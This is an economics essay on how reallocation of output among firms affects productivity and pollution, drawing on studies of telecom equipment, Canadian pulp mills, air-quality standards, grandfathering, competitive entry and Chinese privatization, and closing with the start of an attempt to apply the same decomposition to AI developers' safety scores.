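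Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, found that the industry's productivity grew faster after deregulation, even though the average plant's productivity growth did not speed up. The faster growth came from capital moving to more productive plants. Unproductive plants shrank, and many closed, while productive plants grew disproportionately. Given where the capital was, labor and other inputs that plants can adjust quickly were less well distributed than before, but the movement of capital more than made up for this.

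To say that capital moved to the more productive plants, an economist first has to measure each plant's productivity, which is harder than it sounds. Olley and Pakes assumed that a plant's output follows

y = β₀ + βₐa + βₖk + βₗl + ω + η

where y, k and l are the logarithms of output, capital and labor, and a is the plant's age. The term ω is the plant's lasting productivity, which its managers know and the economist doesn't, and η is a temporary shock or a measurement error.

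A simple regression gives misleading estimates for two reasons. First, managers who know their plant is productive hire more people, so the regression attributes to labor some output that came from high productivity. Second, plants close when their productivity falls too low, but a plant with a lot of capital may stay open at a level where a smaller one would close. Surviving plants with more capital therefore tend to be less productive, and the regression understates what capital contributes. Olley and Pakes dealt with the first problem by inferring productivity from investment, since a plant of a given age and size invests more when it is more productive. They dealt with the second by modeling the decision to close. Their productivity estimates differed markedly from the usual ones.

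In telephone equipment, many of the plants were new and many of the old ones closed, so some of what Olley and Pakes call reallocation would count in the other formulas as entry or exit rather than as business moving among existing firms. The result also followed the end of a monopoly in which the main buyer favored its own subsidiary. It is good evidence for removing such barriers, but it doesn't show that business would move as much in a market that is already open.

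Brown and colleagues studied the same industry and found that the gap between its more and less productive plants widened throughout deregulation. If deregulation mainly drove out bad plants, the gap should have narrowed. Their explanation is that deregulation also makes it cheaper to open or reorganize a plant, so more owners try something new and some fail. They caution that they could measure only revenue, so part of the gap may come from differences in prices.

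### How closely size follows productivity

If markets move business to better firms, the better firms should be larger. The covariance term in the Olley-Pakes formula measures whether they are. Eric Bartelsman, John Haltiwanger and Stefano Scarpetta compared this term across countries in *Cross-Country Differences in Productivity* (2013), using firms' labor productivity and shares of employment.

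In the average American manufacturing industry, the covariance was about 50 log points, so productivity was about 65 percent higher than it would have been if it were unrelated to firm size. In Western Europe the covariance was only 20 to 30 log points, which made productivity 22 to 35 percent higher. In the formerly communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe, it was close to zero or negative when they began to introduce markets, and it rose substantially during the 1990s. This fits the large contribution from reallocation that Melitz and Polanec found in Slovenia.

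Central planning doesn't seem to have made firms more alike. Brown and colleagues found that productivity varied about as much among factories in Soviet Russia, Soviet Ukraine and communist Hungary as among American ones. Together, the two studies suggest that planned economies also had good and bad factories, but the good ones were not especially large.

The covariance is only a correlation. Large firms may be more productive because they are large, for instance because they can afford better machines, in which case moving business to a small but productive firm would not have the same effect. Bartelsman and colleagues use a model to show that taxes, subsidies and other distortions that favor some firms over others could produce the differences between countries, but other causes could too.

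### Firms survive on profit

Even in an open market, firms survive because they are profitable, and profit depends on what customers will pay as well as on efficiency.

Suppose two ice makers each employ ten people. The first makes 120 tons a day and sells them at $50 a ton. The second makes 100 tons a day but sells them at $65 a ton, because it is next to a fishing port and has no competitor nearby. Each spends $6,200 a day, so the first loses $200 on revenue of $6,000, while the second makes $300 on revenue of $6,500. The first plant closes even though it is more efficient, and the industry's daily output per worker falls from 11 tons to 10.

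An economist who sees only revenue will conclude the opposite, because average revenue per worker rises from $625 to $650 when the first plant closes. Most productivity studies have this problem.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005) avoided this problem in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* by choosing eleven products that hardly differ from one factory to another, such as ready-mixed concrete, block ice and cardboard boxes. The Census Bureau had recorded physical quantities as well as revenue for these products, so they could calculate both physical productivity (how much a plant makes from its inputs) and revenue productivity (how much money it takes in from them). They also estimated the demand for each plant's product, meaning how much the plant could sell at a given price.

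Efficient plants tended to charge less, so revenue productivity understated their advantage. Both efficiency and demand helped plants survive, but demand mattered more. Selection on profit therefore favored efficient plants on average, but much less directly than theories of competition often assume.

These products are a favorable case for selection on efficiency. A concrete buyer, for example, cares about little besides price and delivery distance. Where brands, habits or long contracts matter more, efficiency may have even less to do with whether a firm survives.

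### American firms respond less than they used to

The link between performance and growth can also weaken over time. In the United States, the movement of jobs between businesses has been slowing for decades, and since 2000 it has slowed in every sector. Economists measure this movement with the job reallocation rate, which is the number of jobs created at new and growing workplaces plus the number lost at shrinking and closing ones, divided by total employment.

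Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, considered two explanations. Firms may have become more alike, leaving less reason for jobs to move. Or firms may differ as much as ever but respond less to the differences, with productive firms hiring less and unproductive ones shrinking more slowly than they used to. To tell these apart, they used about two million annual observations of manufacturing plants between 1981 and 2010, and then records of firms across the private economy from the late 1990s.

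They found that productivity differences within industries had grown, which rules out the first explanation, and that firms had become less responsive to productivity. In manufacturing, employment growth at young high-tech firms responded to productivity only about half as strongly after 2000 as at its 1990s peak. In the economy as a whole, it responded about two-thirds as strongly. High-tech manufacturers' investment in equipment had also become less responsive.

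The effect on productivity could be large. Decker and colleagues estimate that in high-tech manufacturing, the stronger response of the 1980s and 1990s added as much as half a log point a year to productivity by the late 1990s, while the weaker response subtracted as much as two log points a year by 2010. Their decomposition of American labor productivity growth is consistent with this. According to Equitable Growth's *Declining business dynamism and illusive allocative efficiency*, a 2017 summary of that work, the contribution of reallocation between existing firms declined most after 2000. Net entry also contributed less, and slower improvement within firms was not the main cause of the slowdown.

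Young firms gain and lose jobs faster than old ones, so an economy with fewer start-ups has less reallocation, but Decker and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the overall decline in reallocation to the aging of firms. They suspect that it has become more costly for firms to expand or contract, but they did not observe these costs directly, and the evidence on import competition as a cause was mixed. Their economy-wide measure of productivity is also based on revenue, so a firm that raises its prices looks more productive but has no reason to hire. Growing market power could therefore produce some of the same pattern.

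Less movement of business between firms isn't always a bad sign. In retailing, job reallocation fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s while productivity rose, because national chains displaced independent shops. The chains' stores were about 30 log points more productive and opened and closed far less often. Once business has moved to better firms, there is less reason for it to keep moving. Judging whether a market is working therefore requires knowing whether the better firms are gaining business, not just how much business is moving.

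### Dirty mills and clean mills in Canada

All the studies above are about productivity, which firms have their own reasons to care about. Bernard, Hussain and Sinha (2016), in *Survival of the Cleanest?*, tested whether a market also favors clean producers. They chose Canadian pulp and paper because the industry was shrinking fast. It had 159 mills in 2005 and 84 in 2013, and newsprint production fell by almost half. If competition favored cleaner mills, the closures should have removed the dirtier ones.

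The economists had data on greenhouse gases and two water pollutants, suspended solids and biochemical oxygen demand (the oxygen that waste uses up as it decomposes). The water data covered 72 mills, of which 53 were still operating in 2013. The greenhouse gas data started with 80 mills and also ended with 53. No new mills opened, so entry did not affect the results.

Their formula adapts Levinson's to individual mills and multiplies the channels together instead of adding them:

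Change in emissions = (V₂/V₁) × (Σz₂θ₂ / Σz₁θ₂) × (Σz₁θ₂ / Σz₁θ̄₁) × (Σz₁θ̄₁ / Z₁)

V is total output, z is a mill's emissions intensity, and θ is its share of output. The sums cover only surviving mills, θ̄₁ is a survivor's 2005 share rescaled so that the survivors' shares add up to 1, and Z₁ is the average intensity of all mills in 2005. From left to right, the factors measure the change in total output, improvement at surviving mills, shifts in production among them, and the effect of closures. A factor below 1 lowers emissions. The last factor is below 1 if the mills that closed were dirtier than those that stayed open.

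| Pollutant | Total output | Survivors' intensity | Shift among survivors | Closures | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen demand | 0.686 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 1.002 | 0.659 |
| Suspended solids | 0.670 | 0.843 | 1.070 | 1.021 | 0.617 |
| Greenhouse gases | 0.625 | 0.925 | 0.999 | 0.930 | 0.538 |

These figures are geometric averages over four groups of mills, weighted by each group's emissions in 2005. The industry's emissions fell mostly because it made less pulp and paper. Surviving mills also became somewhat cleaner, especially in suspended solids. The shift of production and the closures together lowered oxygen demand by about 1 percent, raised suspended solids by 9 percent and lowered greenhouse gases by 7 percent. Bernard and colleagues found no clear sign that the market favored cleaner mills.

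The averages combine larger effects that partly cancel out. Among mills that made newsprint and other products from mechanically ground wood, the closures lowered oxygen demand by 20 percent, because the mills that closed had been dirtier. Among mills that bought their fiber from others, the closures raised it by 31 percent, because the mills that closed had been much cleaner. In this second group, shifts in production among the surviving mills lowered oxygen demand by 16 percent but raised greenhouse gases by 16 percent. A mill can be clean in one respect and dirty in another, so a market that favored mills with less of one kind of pollution might increase another.

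Regulation probably didn't give cleaner mills much of an advantage. Federal rules limited oxygen demand to 7.5 kilograms per ton of product and suspended solids to 11.25, and nearly all mills were well below both limits. A mill that discharged a quarter of the legal maximum therefore saved little compared with one that discharged half. Customers don't seem to have rewarded cleaner mills either. According to *Environmental Performance of Canadian Pulp and Paper Plants*, managers in the industry named the government and the public as their most important sources of pressure, not consumer or financial markets.

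Greenhouse gases are the only case in which closures helped on average, although no binding federal limit applied to them. This may be because mills that burn more fossil fuel spend more on it, so some of the most polluting mills may also have been expensive to run. British Columbia also had a carbon tax, which rose to $30 a ton by 2012. But closures made greenhouse gas intensity worse in two of the four groups, so fuel costs can't fully explain the result.

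In earlier decades, the rules had a much larger effect than anything in the table. Canada first limited these discharges in 1971, but only for new mills, and by 1985 only about a tenth of mills had to comply. Such exemptions can give dirty old plants a cost advantage over the clean new ones that might replace them. The government extended the rules to all mills in 1992. Between 1970 and 2008, oxygen demand fell by 97 percent and suspended solids by 90 percent, which Bernard and colleagues attribute to enforcement.

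The study's main strength is that it measures output in tons for the water pollutants, so prices can't distort those results. Its main weakness is that the water figures leave out more than half of the mills operating in 2005, because their owners didn't belong to the trade association or didn't supply complete data. The collapse in demand for newsprint was also unusual. Mills may have closed because of what they made or where they were, and cleanliness might matter more when demand is steadier.

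### When the harm falls on outsiders

The Canadian result is less surprising given that competition puts at least some pressure on firms that waste labor and materials, but not on firms whose pollution harms only outsiders. If running a cleaner mill costs more, competition may even favor the dirtier one.

Suppose two firms make the same product and together sell 100 tons a year. The cleaner firm charges $100 a ton. The dirtier firm spends less on filters, so it charges $94. Over five years, each firm cuts its emissions by 1 kilogram per ton, but the dirtier firm's lower price attracts customers.

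| Firm | Share, period 1 | Kilograms per ton, period 1 | Share, period 2 | Kilograms per ton, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 0.6 | 4 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Dirtier | 0.4 | 10 | 0.7 | 9 |
| Industry average | | 6.4 | | 7.2 |

The industry has become dirtier even though every firm has become cleaner. Within-firm change lowers the average by 1 kilogram, but reallocation raises it by 0.3×(9 − 3) = 1.8. All the formulas described earlier that track surviving firms give this same split, because both firms improved equally. Each percentage point of the market that moves to the dirtier firm adds 0.06 kilograms, so the average rises whenever that firm gains more than a sixth of the market.

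Now suppose each kilogram does $2 of damage to people living nearby. A ton from the cleaner firm costs $106 in total, including $6 of damage, while a ton from the dirtier firm costs $112, including $18 of damage. Moving a ton to the cleaner firm would cost the buyer $6 and save the neighbors $12. The neighbors could pay the buyer $9 to switch, and both would be better off.

Economists call this misallocation. *Misallocation* (Klenow 2023) defines it as a situation in which a planner could move resources through targeted taxes and subsidies, at no net cost to the budget, and make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Klenow's example is taxing activities that pollute and subsidizing those that don't. By this definition, business can be badly misallocated even in a market where the most profitable firms always grow fastest.

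The general condition is easy to derive. Suppose each firm's market share changes in proportion to how far its profit rate, π, is above or below the industry average:

sᵢ₂ − sᵢ₁ = k × sᵢ₁ × (πᵢ − π̄)

Here π̄ is the share-weighted average profit rate, and k measures how quickly business responds to profit. Multiplying each change by the firm's old emissions intensity, zᵢ₁, and adding up gives

Reallocation = k × Cov(π, z)

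where the covariance uses the old shares as weights. Reallocation makes the industry cleaner only if the more profitable firms are also the cleaner ones. If they are the dirtier ones, a more responsive market (a larger k) makes the industry dirtier faster. A decline in responsiveness like the one in the United States would then be good for the environment.

Reallocation helped to clean up American manufacturing, but its measured effect in Chinese and Finnish manufacturing was the opposite. The American result may be partly explained by the fact that dirty plants are sometimes also wasteful, so ordinary competition removes some pollution by accident.

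A government can change the sign by changing what is profitable. In the two-firm example, if the firms pass the whole cost on to their customers, a tax of $1 per kilogram raises both prices to $103, and any higher tax makes the cleaner firm cheaper. A legal limit can also work, but only if it is strict enough. A limit of 5 kilograms per ton would force the dirtier firm to re-equip or close, but a limit of 12 would affect neither firm, much like the Canadian limits after 2005.

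Publishing each firm's emissions is cheaper for the government than either, but it depends on customers choosing cleaner firms. In the example, they would have to pay $6 more per ton to spare other people $12 of damage. Some might do so out of conscience or to protect their reputations. Customers who are at risk themselves, such as airline passengers, have a much stronger reason to pay for safety, if they can tell which firms are safe.

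## What makes existing firms change instead of closing

When a tax or a strict legal limit makes a dirty firm's old methods expensive, the owner can re-equip, keep the old methods and sell less, or close the firm. Each response lowers the firm's emissions, but only the first is reform. The owner's choice depends on the cost of re-equipping, whether the rules cover old plants, what competitors are doing and who controls the firm.

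### The fixed cost of re-equipping

Some costs of cleaner production rise with output, such as the extra cost of low-sulfur fuel. Others, such as the price of a large filter, are about the same however much the plant makes. Najjar and Cherniwchan built a model in which these fixed costs determine whether regulation leads plants to become cleaner or to close.

Firms in the model differ in productivity, and each pays a fixed cost f to stay open. The government taxes the pollution of firms that use the old method, but not of firms that use the cleanest method available. A firm can therefore escape the tax by paying a fixed cost F to retrofit. Let A be the firm's profit before any fixed costs, and let d be the fraction of A that remains if the firm pays the tax instead. Its options are:

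- Retrofit, and earn A − f − F
- Carry on as before, and earn dA − f
- Close, and earn nothing

A firm does better to retrofit than to carry on if A is greater than F/(1 − d). The tax takes a fraction of a firm's profit, so it costs a productive firm more than an unproductive one, while the retrofit costs both the same. Productive firms therefore have more reason to retrofit. The table shows what four firms would do if f is 10 and the tax takes a fifth of their profit before fixed costs.

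| Profit before fixed costs | If a retrofit costs 1 | If a retrofit costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | Closes | Closes |
| 12 | Retrofits | Closes |
| 40 | Retrofits | Carries on, with a fifth less revenue |
| 150 | Retrofits | Retrofits |

Three of the four firms reform when retrofitting is cheap, but only one does when it is expensive. In that case, the industry's emissions fall mainly because the other firms shrink or close. In the full model, firms can also adopt a state-of-the-art technology that reduces both labor and pollution. The most productive firms adopt it even without regulation, so the tax doesn't affect them.

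In this example, a stricter rule would lead to more reform and more closures. Suppose a retrofit costs 20 and the tax rises from one-fifth of profit to three-fifths. The firm with a profit of 40 would earn 6 by carrying on and 10 by retrofitting, so it retrofits. But a firm with a profit of 20, which could have carried on under the lower tax, closes. A government that wants reform without closures could pay part of the retrofit's cost. A grant of 19 would turn the right-hand column into the left-hand one, although some of the money would go to the firm that would have retrofitted anyway.

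Besides the obstacle of equipment, Foster and colleagues describe a bargaining problem that can deter investment. Once a firm has bought machinery that it can't easily resell, its workers can demand higher wages, because the firm can't recover its money by pulling out. A firm that expects this may decide not to invest. Firms may also be unaware of better methods. Foster and colleagues cite studies in which knowledge of a new technology took years to spread among firms that made related products.

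### One policy and two pollutants

The Canadian air standards of 2000 are a good test of the model because they covered two pollutants that differ in how much they cost to control. The standards required every sizable town to keep fine particles below 30 micrograms per cubic meter over a day, and ozone below 65 parts per billion over eight hours, by the end of 2010. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone, so the ozone standard led to controls on them.

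In towns that exceeded a threshold, the stricter permits applied to industries such as pulp and paper, lumber, steel, metal smelting and concrete. A plant could usually comply by making technical changes that the federal government had recommended for its industry, or by cutting back the polluting activity. These two responses are close to the model's first two options.

A plant can often cut nitrogen oxides by fitting a different burner, which engineers estimate costs $200 to $1,000 per ton of pollution avoided. Cutting fine particles usually takes a large filtration system. The estimates are $1,000 to $20,000 per ton for an electrostatic precipitator, which traps particles with an electric charge, and $2,000 to $100,000 for a baghouse, which passes the exhaust through fabric filters. By these estimates, particles are more expensive to control, but the estimates combine fixed and running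 costs, so they only partly support the model's assumption.

A recession or a fall in demand for lumber could also change regulated plants' emissions. To separate out the effect of regulation, Najjar and Cherniwchan used a triple-difference design, which subtracts the changes at plants the rules did not target. The made-up example below shows percentage-point changes in emissions over the same period.

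| | Targeted industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns above the threshold | −30 | −10 | −20 |
| Towns below the threshold | −8 | −3 | −5 |

Subtracting the other industries removes anything that affected the whole town, such as a local recession. Subtracting the towns below the threshold removes anything that affected the targeted industries everywhere. The remaining −15 is the estimated effect of regulation.

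The equation they estimated does the same thing for individual plants:

y = β₁T₁ + β₂T₂ + plant effect + town-year effect + industry-year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of a plant's emissions, emissions intensity or output. T₁ is 1 in years when the particle standard applied to the plant and 0 otherwise, and T₂ does the same for the ozone standard. The three effects control for each plant's permanent characteristics and for shocks to each town and industry, so β₁ and β₂ measure how y changed at a plant when its regulatory status changed.

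The study covered 149 towns and cities from 2004 to 2010. During the 2000s, 40 percent of them changed status under at least one standard. Wind carries much of the pollution long distances, some of it from the United States, so a single plant usually could not control whether its town was above the threshold.

| Effect on the average affected plant or industry | Fine particles | Nitrogen oxides |
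|---|---|---|
| Emissions | −15% | −33% |
| Emissions intensity | −4% (not significant) | −29% |
| Output | −11% | −4% (not significant) |
| Number of plants per industry and town | −1.1 | −0.5 (not significant) |

These results fit the model, but the estimates are imprecise. The 29 percent fall in nitrogen oxide intensity is significant only at the 10 percent level. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 44 percent to a rise of 1 percent, and the interval for fine particles from a fall of 21 percent to a rise of 16 percent. The two intervals overlap widely, so chance could account for much of the difference between the pollutants. The estimated effect on the output of plants that emit nitrogen oxides is even less certain, since the data are compatible with either a fall or a rise of about 30 percent. Najjar and Cherniwchan also read their logarithmic coefficients directly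 as percentages, but the 29 percent fall is closer to 25 percent when converted exactly.

### Which plants re-equipped

More specifically, the model predicts that plants' responses to the particle standard should vary widely with their productivity, and that their responses to the ozone standard should vary less. To test this, Najjar and Cherniwchan sorted plants into three groups by initial value added per worker. In the table, an asterisk marks an effect significant at the 10 percent level or better.

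| Initial productivity | Particle intensity (%) | Sales of particle emitters (%) | Nitrogen oxide intensity (%) | Sales of nitrogen oxide emitters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +4 | −20* | −41* | −5 |
| Middle third | −25* | −3 | −28* | −6 |
| Highest third | −2 | −1 | −18 | 0 |

Under the particle standard, the least productive plants kept their methods and sold less, while those in the middle became cleaner without selling significantly less. The most productive plants hardly responded. In the model, this is because they already use the cleanest technology, but the economists had no data on the plants' equipment to confirm this. Under the ozone standard, even the least productive plants became cleaner. This pattern is better evidence for the role of fixed costs than the averages are, because a general difference between the pollutants would not explain why the response to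 the particle standard depended so much on productivity.

The economists also considered other explanations. If plants had cut nitrogen oxides by switching to more expensive fuels or materials, their spending on these should have risen, but the economists found no increase. They also found no rise in productivity, which some economists argue regulation can bring about by prompting innovation.

They then estimated how much the standards contributed to the fall in Canadian manufacturing's emissions intensity between 2004 and 2010, and through which channels. The figures are percentages of the total fall.

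| Pollutant | Cleaner methods | Reallocation | Closures | Interaction | All effects of the standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 3 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 41 | 14 | 9 | −3 | 61 |

Cleaner methods accounted for two-thirds of the ozone standard's effect and about a sixth of the particle standard's. The contributions of reallocation and closures to the nitrogen oxide total are doubtful because they rely on effects on output and plant numbers that were not statistically significant.

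All these results come from the 2017 working paper. The version Najjar and Cherniwchan published in 2021, *Environmental Regulations and the Cleanup of Manufacturing*, attributes just under 40 percent of the clean-up to air quality standards, well below the earlier figure of 61 percent for nitrogen oxides. The exact percentages in the tables are therefore best treated as provisional.

Other policies have changed existing plants. Najjar and Cherniwchan cite a study that found a British carbon tax lowered energy use per unit of output by 18 percent at the factories it affected. But such changes aren't always permanent. Canadian permits became less strict when a town's air improved, so some plants got permission to replace clean equipment with cheaper, dirtier equipment. One plant replaced a burner that had low nitrogen oxide emissions with one that polluted more.

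Regulated plants that stay open can also become less productive and export less. At the least productive Canadian plants under the particle standard, value added per worker fell by about a quarter, because they produced less without cutting their workforce. Najjar's 2018 thesis, *Essays on the economics of environmental regulation*, finds that regulation made some of the less productive exporters stop selling abroad, and that those that continued exported less. In the United States, *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (2012) used nearly 1.2 million annual observations of factories from 1972 to 1993. It links stricter air quality rules to a fall of about 2.6 percent in the total factor productivity of polluting plants that survived. This estimate leaves out the plants that closed, for which the rules may have been much more expensive.

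### Rules that spare old plants

Regulators often try to avoid closures by exempting existing plants from new rules, a practice known as grandfathering. A reasonable argument for this is that building a filter into a new factory is usually cheaper than adding one to an old factory. Exemptions are also easier to pass, because existing plants have owners and workers who can object, while unbuilt plants do not.

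Since 1970, the US Clean Air Act has set stricter national standards for new factories and power stations than for existing ones. This makes it more expensive to replace an old plant but not to keep one, so owners may keep old plants longer.

Suppose an old plant costs $50 a ton to run, and this rises by $1 a year as the plant wears out. A new plant could make the same product for $50 a ton, including construction, so the owner is ready to replace the old one. Replacing it would cut emissions from 10 kilograms a ton to 6. The government then requires filters on new plants, which would cut emissions to 2 kilograms a ton but raise a new plant's total cost to $55 a ton. The owner now keeps the old plant for another five years.

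During those five years, the plant emits 4 kilograms a ton more than its replacement would have emitted without the rule. After the replacement, emissions are 4 kilograms a ton lower than they would have been. If output stays the same, the rule therefore takes ten years to break even on total emissions. If the government had also required a filter costing the same $5 a ton on the old plant, the owner would have had no reason to delay.

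Stricter rules for new sources seem to have substantially delayed the replacement of old equipment at American electric utilities. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, estimated that the rules raised the equipment's average age by about three years, or roughly a fifth. They did not find that this aging significantly increased emissions, so the harm to air quality is less certain than the delay.

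Exemptions can also discourage reform. Under the Clean Air Act, an existing plant may lose its exemption if the owner modifies it in a way that significantly raises emissions. Routine maintenance doesn't count, but owners and regulators have often disagreed about what is routine. An owner who wants to install a more efficient boiler may therefore decide to keep patching the old one. In *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, List, Millimet and McHone (2004) studied factories in New York State in the 1980s and found that the review of new and modified sources discouraged owners from modifying their plants and did little to hasten the closure of dirty ones.

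So an exempt plant might neither change nor close. Its owner is responding sensibly to the rules, though an observer might mistake this for structural inertia. Canada's older pulp mills had a similar exemption until 1992. By contrast, the air standards of 2000 applied to existing plants through their annual permits, so owners could not avoid them by keeping old equipment.

### Pressure from newcomers

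Competition can also make a firm change. An incumbent that earns good profits without improving has little reason to accept the expense and disruption of changing, but a strong newcomer can take those profits away.

A strong new rival can push an existing firm to reform if the firm has a realistic chance of keeping up, but can discourage a firm that doesn't. Suppose a leading firm earns 10 if it stands still and 13 if it innovates, a gain of 3. If a strong rival enters, the leader earns nothing by standing still but still earns 13 by innovating, so its gain from innovating rises to 13. A firm that is far behind might earn 4 by standing still and 7 by innovating, also a gain of 3. If the rival would beat it either way, that gain falls to zero.

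In *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (2009), Aghion, Blundell, Griffith and colleagues found this pattern among existing firms in Britain when foreign companies opened new operations in their industries. More foreign entry led to faster productivity growth and more patents among incumbents in technologically advanced industries, but not in industries that lagged far behind. Foreign companies might have chosen industries that were already improving, so the researchers used changes in European and British policy that had made entry easier in some industries than in others. They measured distance from the technological frontier mainly for whole industries, so their results are weaker evidence about leaders and laggards within the same industry.

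A newcomer can have this effect without opening a plant. Iron ore producers around the Great Lakes had faced almost no foreign competition in their home market for about a century. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago at much lower prices. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) found that American and Canadian producers doubled their output per worker within a few years, after a decade of little change. Most of the gains came from changes in work practices, such as cutting overstaffed repair crews and keeping equipment running for more of the day. The producers could have made many of these changes earlier, but they had been under much less pressure to do so.

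In steel, newcomers opened minimills, which mostly melt scrap in electric furnaces and can operate profitably on a smaller scale than traditional integrated mills, which make steel from iron ore. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015), in *Reallocation and Technology*, followed American steel plants from 1963 to 2002. They attribute about a third of the industry's productivity growth to minimills displacing the older technology. Competition from minimills also led to a revival among the integrated mills, partly because business moved from the weaker ones to the stronger ones.

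An economist who looked only at a decomposition of productivity growth could easily miss the minimills' influence. Foster and colleagues found that changes within plants accounted for 93 percent of the growth in the steel industry's output per hour between 1977 and 1987. This doesn't contradict the evidence of the minimills' influence, because the two results cover different periods and measures of productivity, and a decomposition shows where productivity rose but not why.

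The difference can be large. Suppose one incumbent has the whole market and scores 50. A newcomer scoring 60 takes a tenth of the market, and the incumbent responds by raising its score to 58. The industry average rises from 50 to 0.9×58 + 0.1×60 = 58.2.

| Formula | Within | Reallocation | Cross | Entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHK | +8.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 | +1.0 | 8.2 |
| Melitz and Polanec | +8.0 | 0.0 | – | +0.2 | 8.2 |

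If the incumbent would not have improved without the newcomer, entry caused the whole 8.2-point rise. But the FHK formula attributes 1 point to entry, and the Melitz and Polanec formula attributes only 0.2. The closer the incumbent comes to matching the newcomer, the less the Melitz and Polanec formula attributes to entry. If the newcomer had only threatened to enter, both formulas would attribute the whole improvement to change within the firm.

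Existing firms can therefore account for a large share of an industry's improvement even if they improve only when newcomers force them to. Someone who took the steel figures as proof that entry was unimportant might support protecting the integrated mills from minimills, which would remove some of the pressure that had made the integrated mills improve.

These studies are about productivity and innovation, not pollution or accidents. Where customers buy mainly on price, pressure from a cheaper rival may also lead an incumbent to spend less on filters or safety. The iron ore producers responded to low prices by cutting costs, and a chemical plant that responded by cutting its maintenance crews could become more dangerous.

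### The same firm under a new owner

An owner who won't change a firm can sell it to one who will. The firm keeps its plants and many of its employees, but the new owner decides what to invest in and whom to hire or dismiss. If a firm's ownership is holding it back, a sale could achieve much of what replacing the firm would, without closing it.

China's reform of its state-owned manufacturers is a large test of this idea. Under the slogan "grasp the large, let go of the small", the government restructured the state firms it kept, sold others and closed many of the rest. The number of majority state-owned firms in the data fell from about 17,300 in 1998 to 3,400 in 2008. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (Wang 2025, revised October 2026) compares 8,695 privatized firms with 1,608 that stayed state-owned throughout and survived to 2008. Another 15,235 state firms disappeared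 from the data before then.

Wang estimates three kinds of productivity for each firm, which measure how effectively it uses capital, labor and materials. Overstaffing was a particular problem at state firms, and a single measure of productivity would not show whether a new owner had dealt with it. Each kind of productivity follows

ωₜ = ρωₜ₋₁ + year effect + ownership effect + shock

where ω is the logarithm of productivity and ρ is the fraction of it that carries over from one year to the next. The effect of privatization is the ownership effect after the sale minus the ownership effect before it, with both measured against the state firms that the government kept. Subtracting the earlier effect matters because the government did not choose which firms to sell at random.

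Privatization raised labor productivity in firms sold to private or foreign owners by 0.023 log points a year in the first three years, including the year of the sale. The later effect was −0.011 a year, which isn't significantly different from zero. About 84 percent of labor productivity carries over each year, so the gain builds to about 6 percent by the third year and is almost gone by the sixth. When Wang compares the firms year by year instead, the gain lasts. Privatization raised capital productivity slightly at first and then lowered it. Firms also used materials a little less effectively after the sale, which Wang suggests was because they had lost the state sector's preferential access to supplies.

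Privatization had much better results among firms that already existed in 1998, which had the worst overstaffing. For them, the annual effect on labor productivity was 0.081 in the first three years and 0.112 after that. Sustained for six years, these effects would raise labor productivity by about half. New ownership seems to have made a large difference where the old owner had tolerated an obvious problem, and little difference elsewhere.

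Wang also applies the Melitz and Polanec formula to the state sector alone, weighting each firm by the logarithm of its sales. The figures are changes in log points between 1999 and 2008.

| Source of the change | Capital productivity | Labor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement at surviving state firms | +1.57 | +1.19 |
| Reallocation among them | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Firms that left the data | −0.06 | +0.24 |
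| Firms that left state ownership | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Firms that entered the state sector | +0.57 | +0.52 |
| Total | +2.04 | +1.96 |

Most of the improvement came from firms that the state owned in both years. The disappearance of overstaffed firms accounted for about an eighth of the gain in labor productivity. Entrants contributed more than a quarter of each total, but some were existing firms that came under state ownership or first appeared in the data after 1999.

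The figures for firms that left state ownership are small and negative because these firms were slightly more productive in 1999 than the surviving state firms, so their departure lowered the state sector's average. The figures don't measure how the firms performed under their new owners, so they don't mean that privatization failed. A decomposition of all Chinese manufacturing would count these firms as survivors and any improvement after the sale as change within the firm.

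A comparison of firms that operated in every year from 1999 to 2008 avoids this problem. Capital productivity grew by 17.5 percent a year at the state firms the government kept and by 16.8 percent at the ones it privatized. Labor productivity grew by 13.2 percent a year at the firms the government kept and by 15.0 percent at the privatized ones. The firms the government kept increased their output by about 10 percent a year while their capital hardly changed and their workforce shrank by about 2 percent a year. Firms that had always been private improved more slowly, but from a higher starting point.

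Wang's findings therefore only weakly support the idea that a firm needs a new owner to change. They also don't show that state ownership works just as well. The comparison group includes only surviving firms that the government chose to keep, so it leaves out the thousands of state firms that did badly. Wang also measures output by revenue, and privatized firms tended to charge higher markups, which would make privatization look better than it was.

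The firms that stayed state-owned had not changed owners, but the state had begun to close firms like them in large numbers. The threat of closure may have pushed their managers to cut staff and use equipment better, much as competition from Brazilian ore did at the mines around the Great Lakes. Wang doesn't test this, and the decomposition would count the result as improvement at surviving firms whether or not the threat caused it.

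## Measuring the channels among AI developers

Splitting a change in AI safety among the channels requires a safety score for each developer at two dates, measured the same way both times, and each developer's share of the industry at those dates. Governments collect such data on steel mills. For AI developers, the scores are mostly expert opinion and some of the shares are secret, but attempting the calculation shows how much the answer depends on these inputs.

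Ideally, the score would measure the harm a developer causes per unit of use, much like emissions intensity. Researchers could in principle count leaked passwords or bad medical advice this way. They can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, so raters grade practices they expect to make catastrophes less likely, such as testing, written rules and openness.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

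The most useful rating for this purpose is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, has published four editions since late 2024, the latest in July 2026. Its staff gather evidence on nine companies from published documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a voluntary company survey. Seven outside experts grade the companies from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), each covering the domains they know well out of six. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

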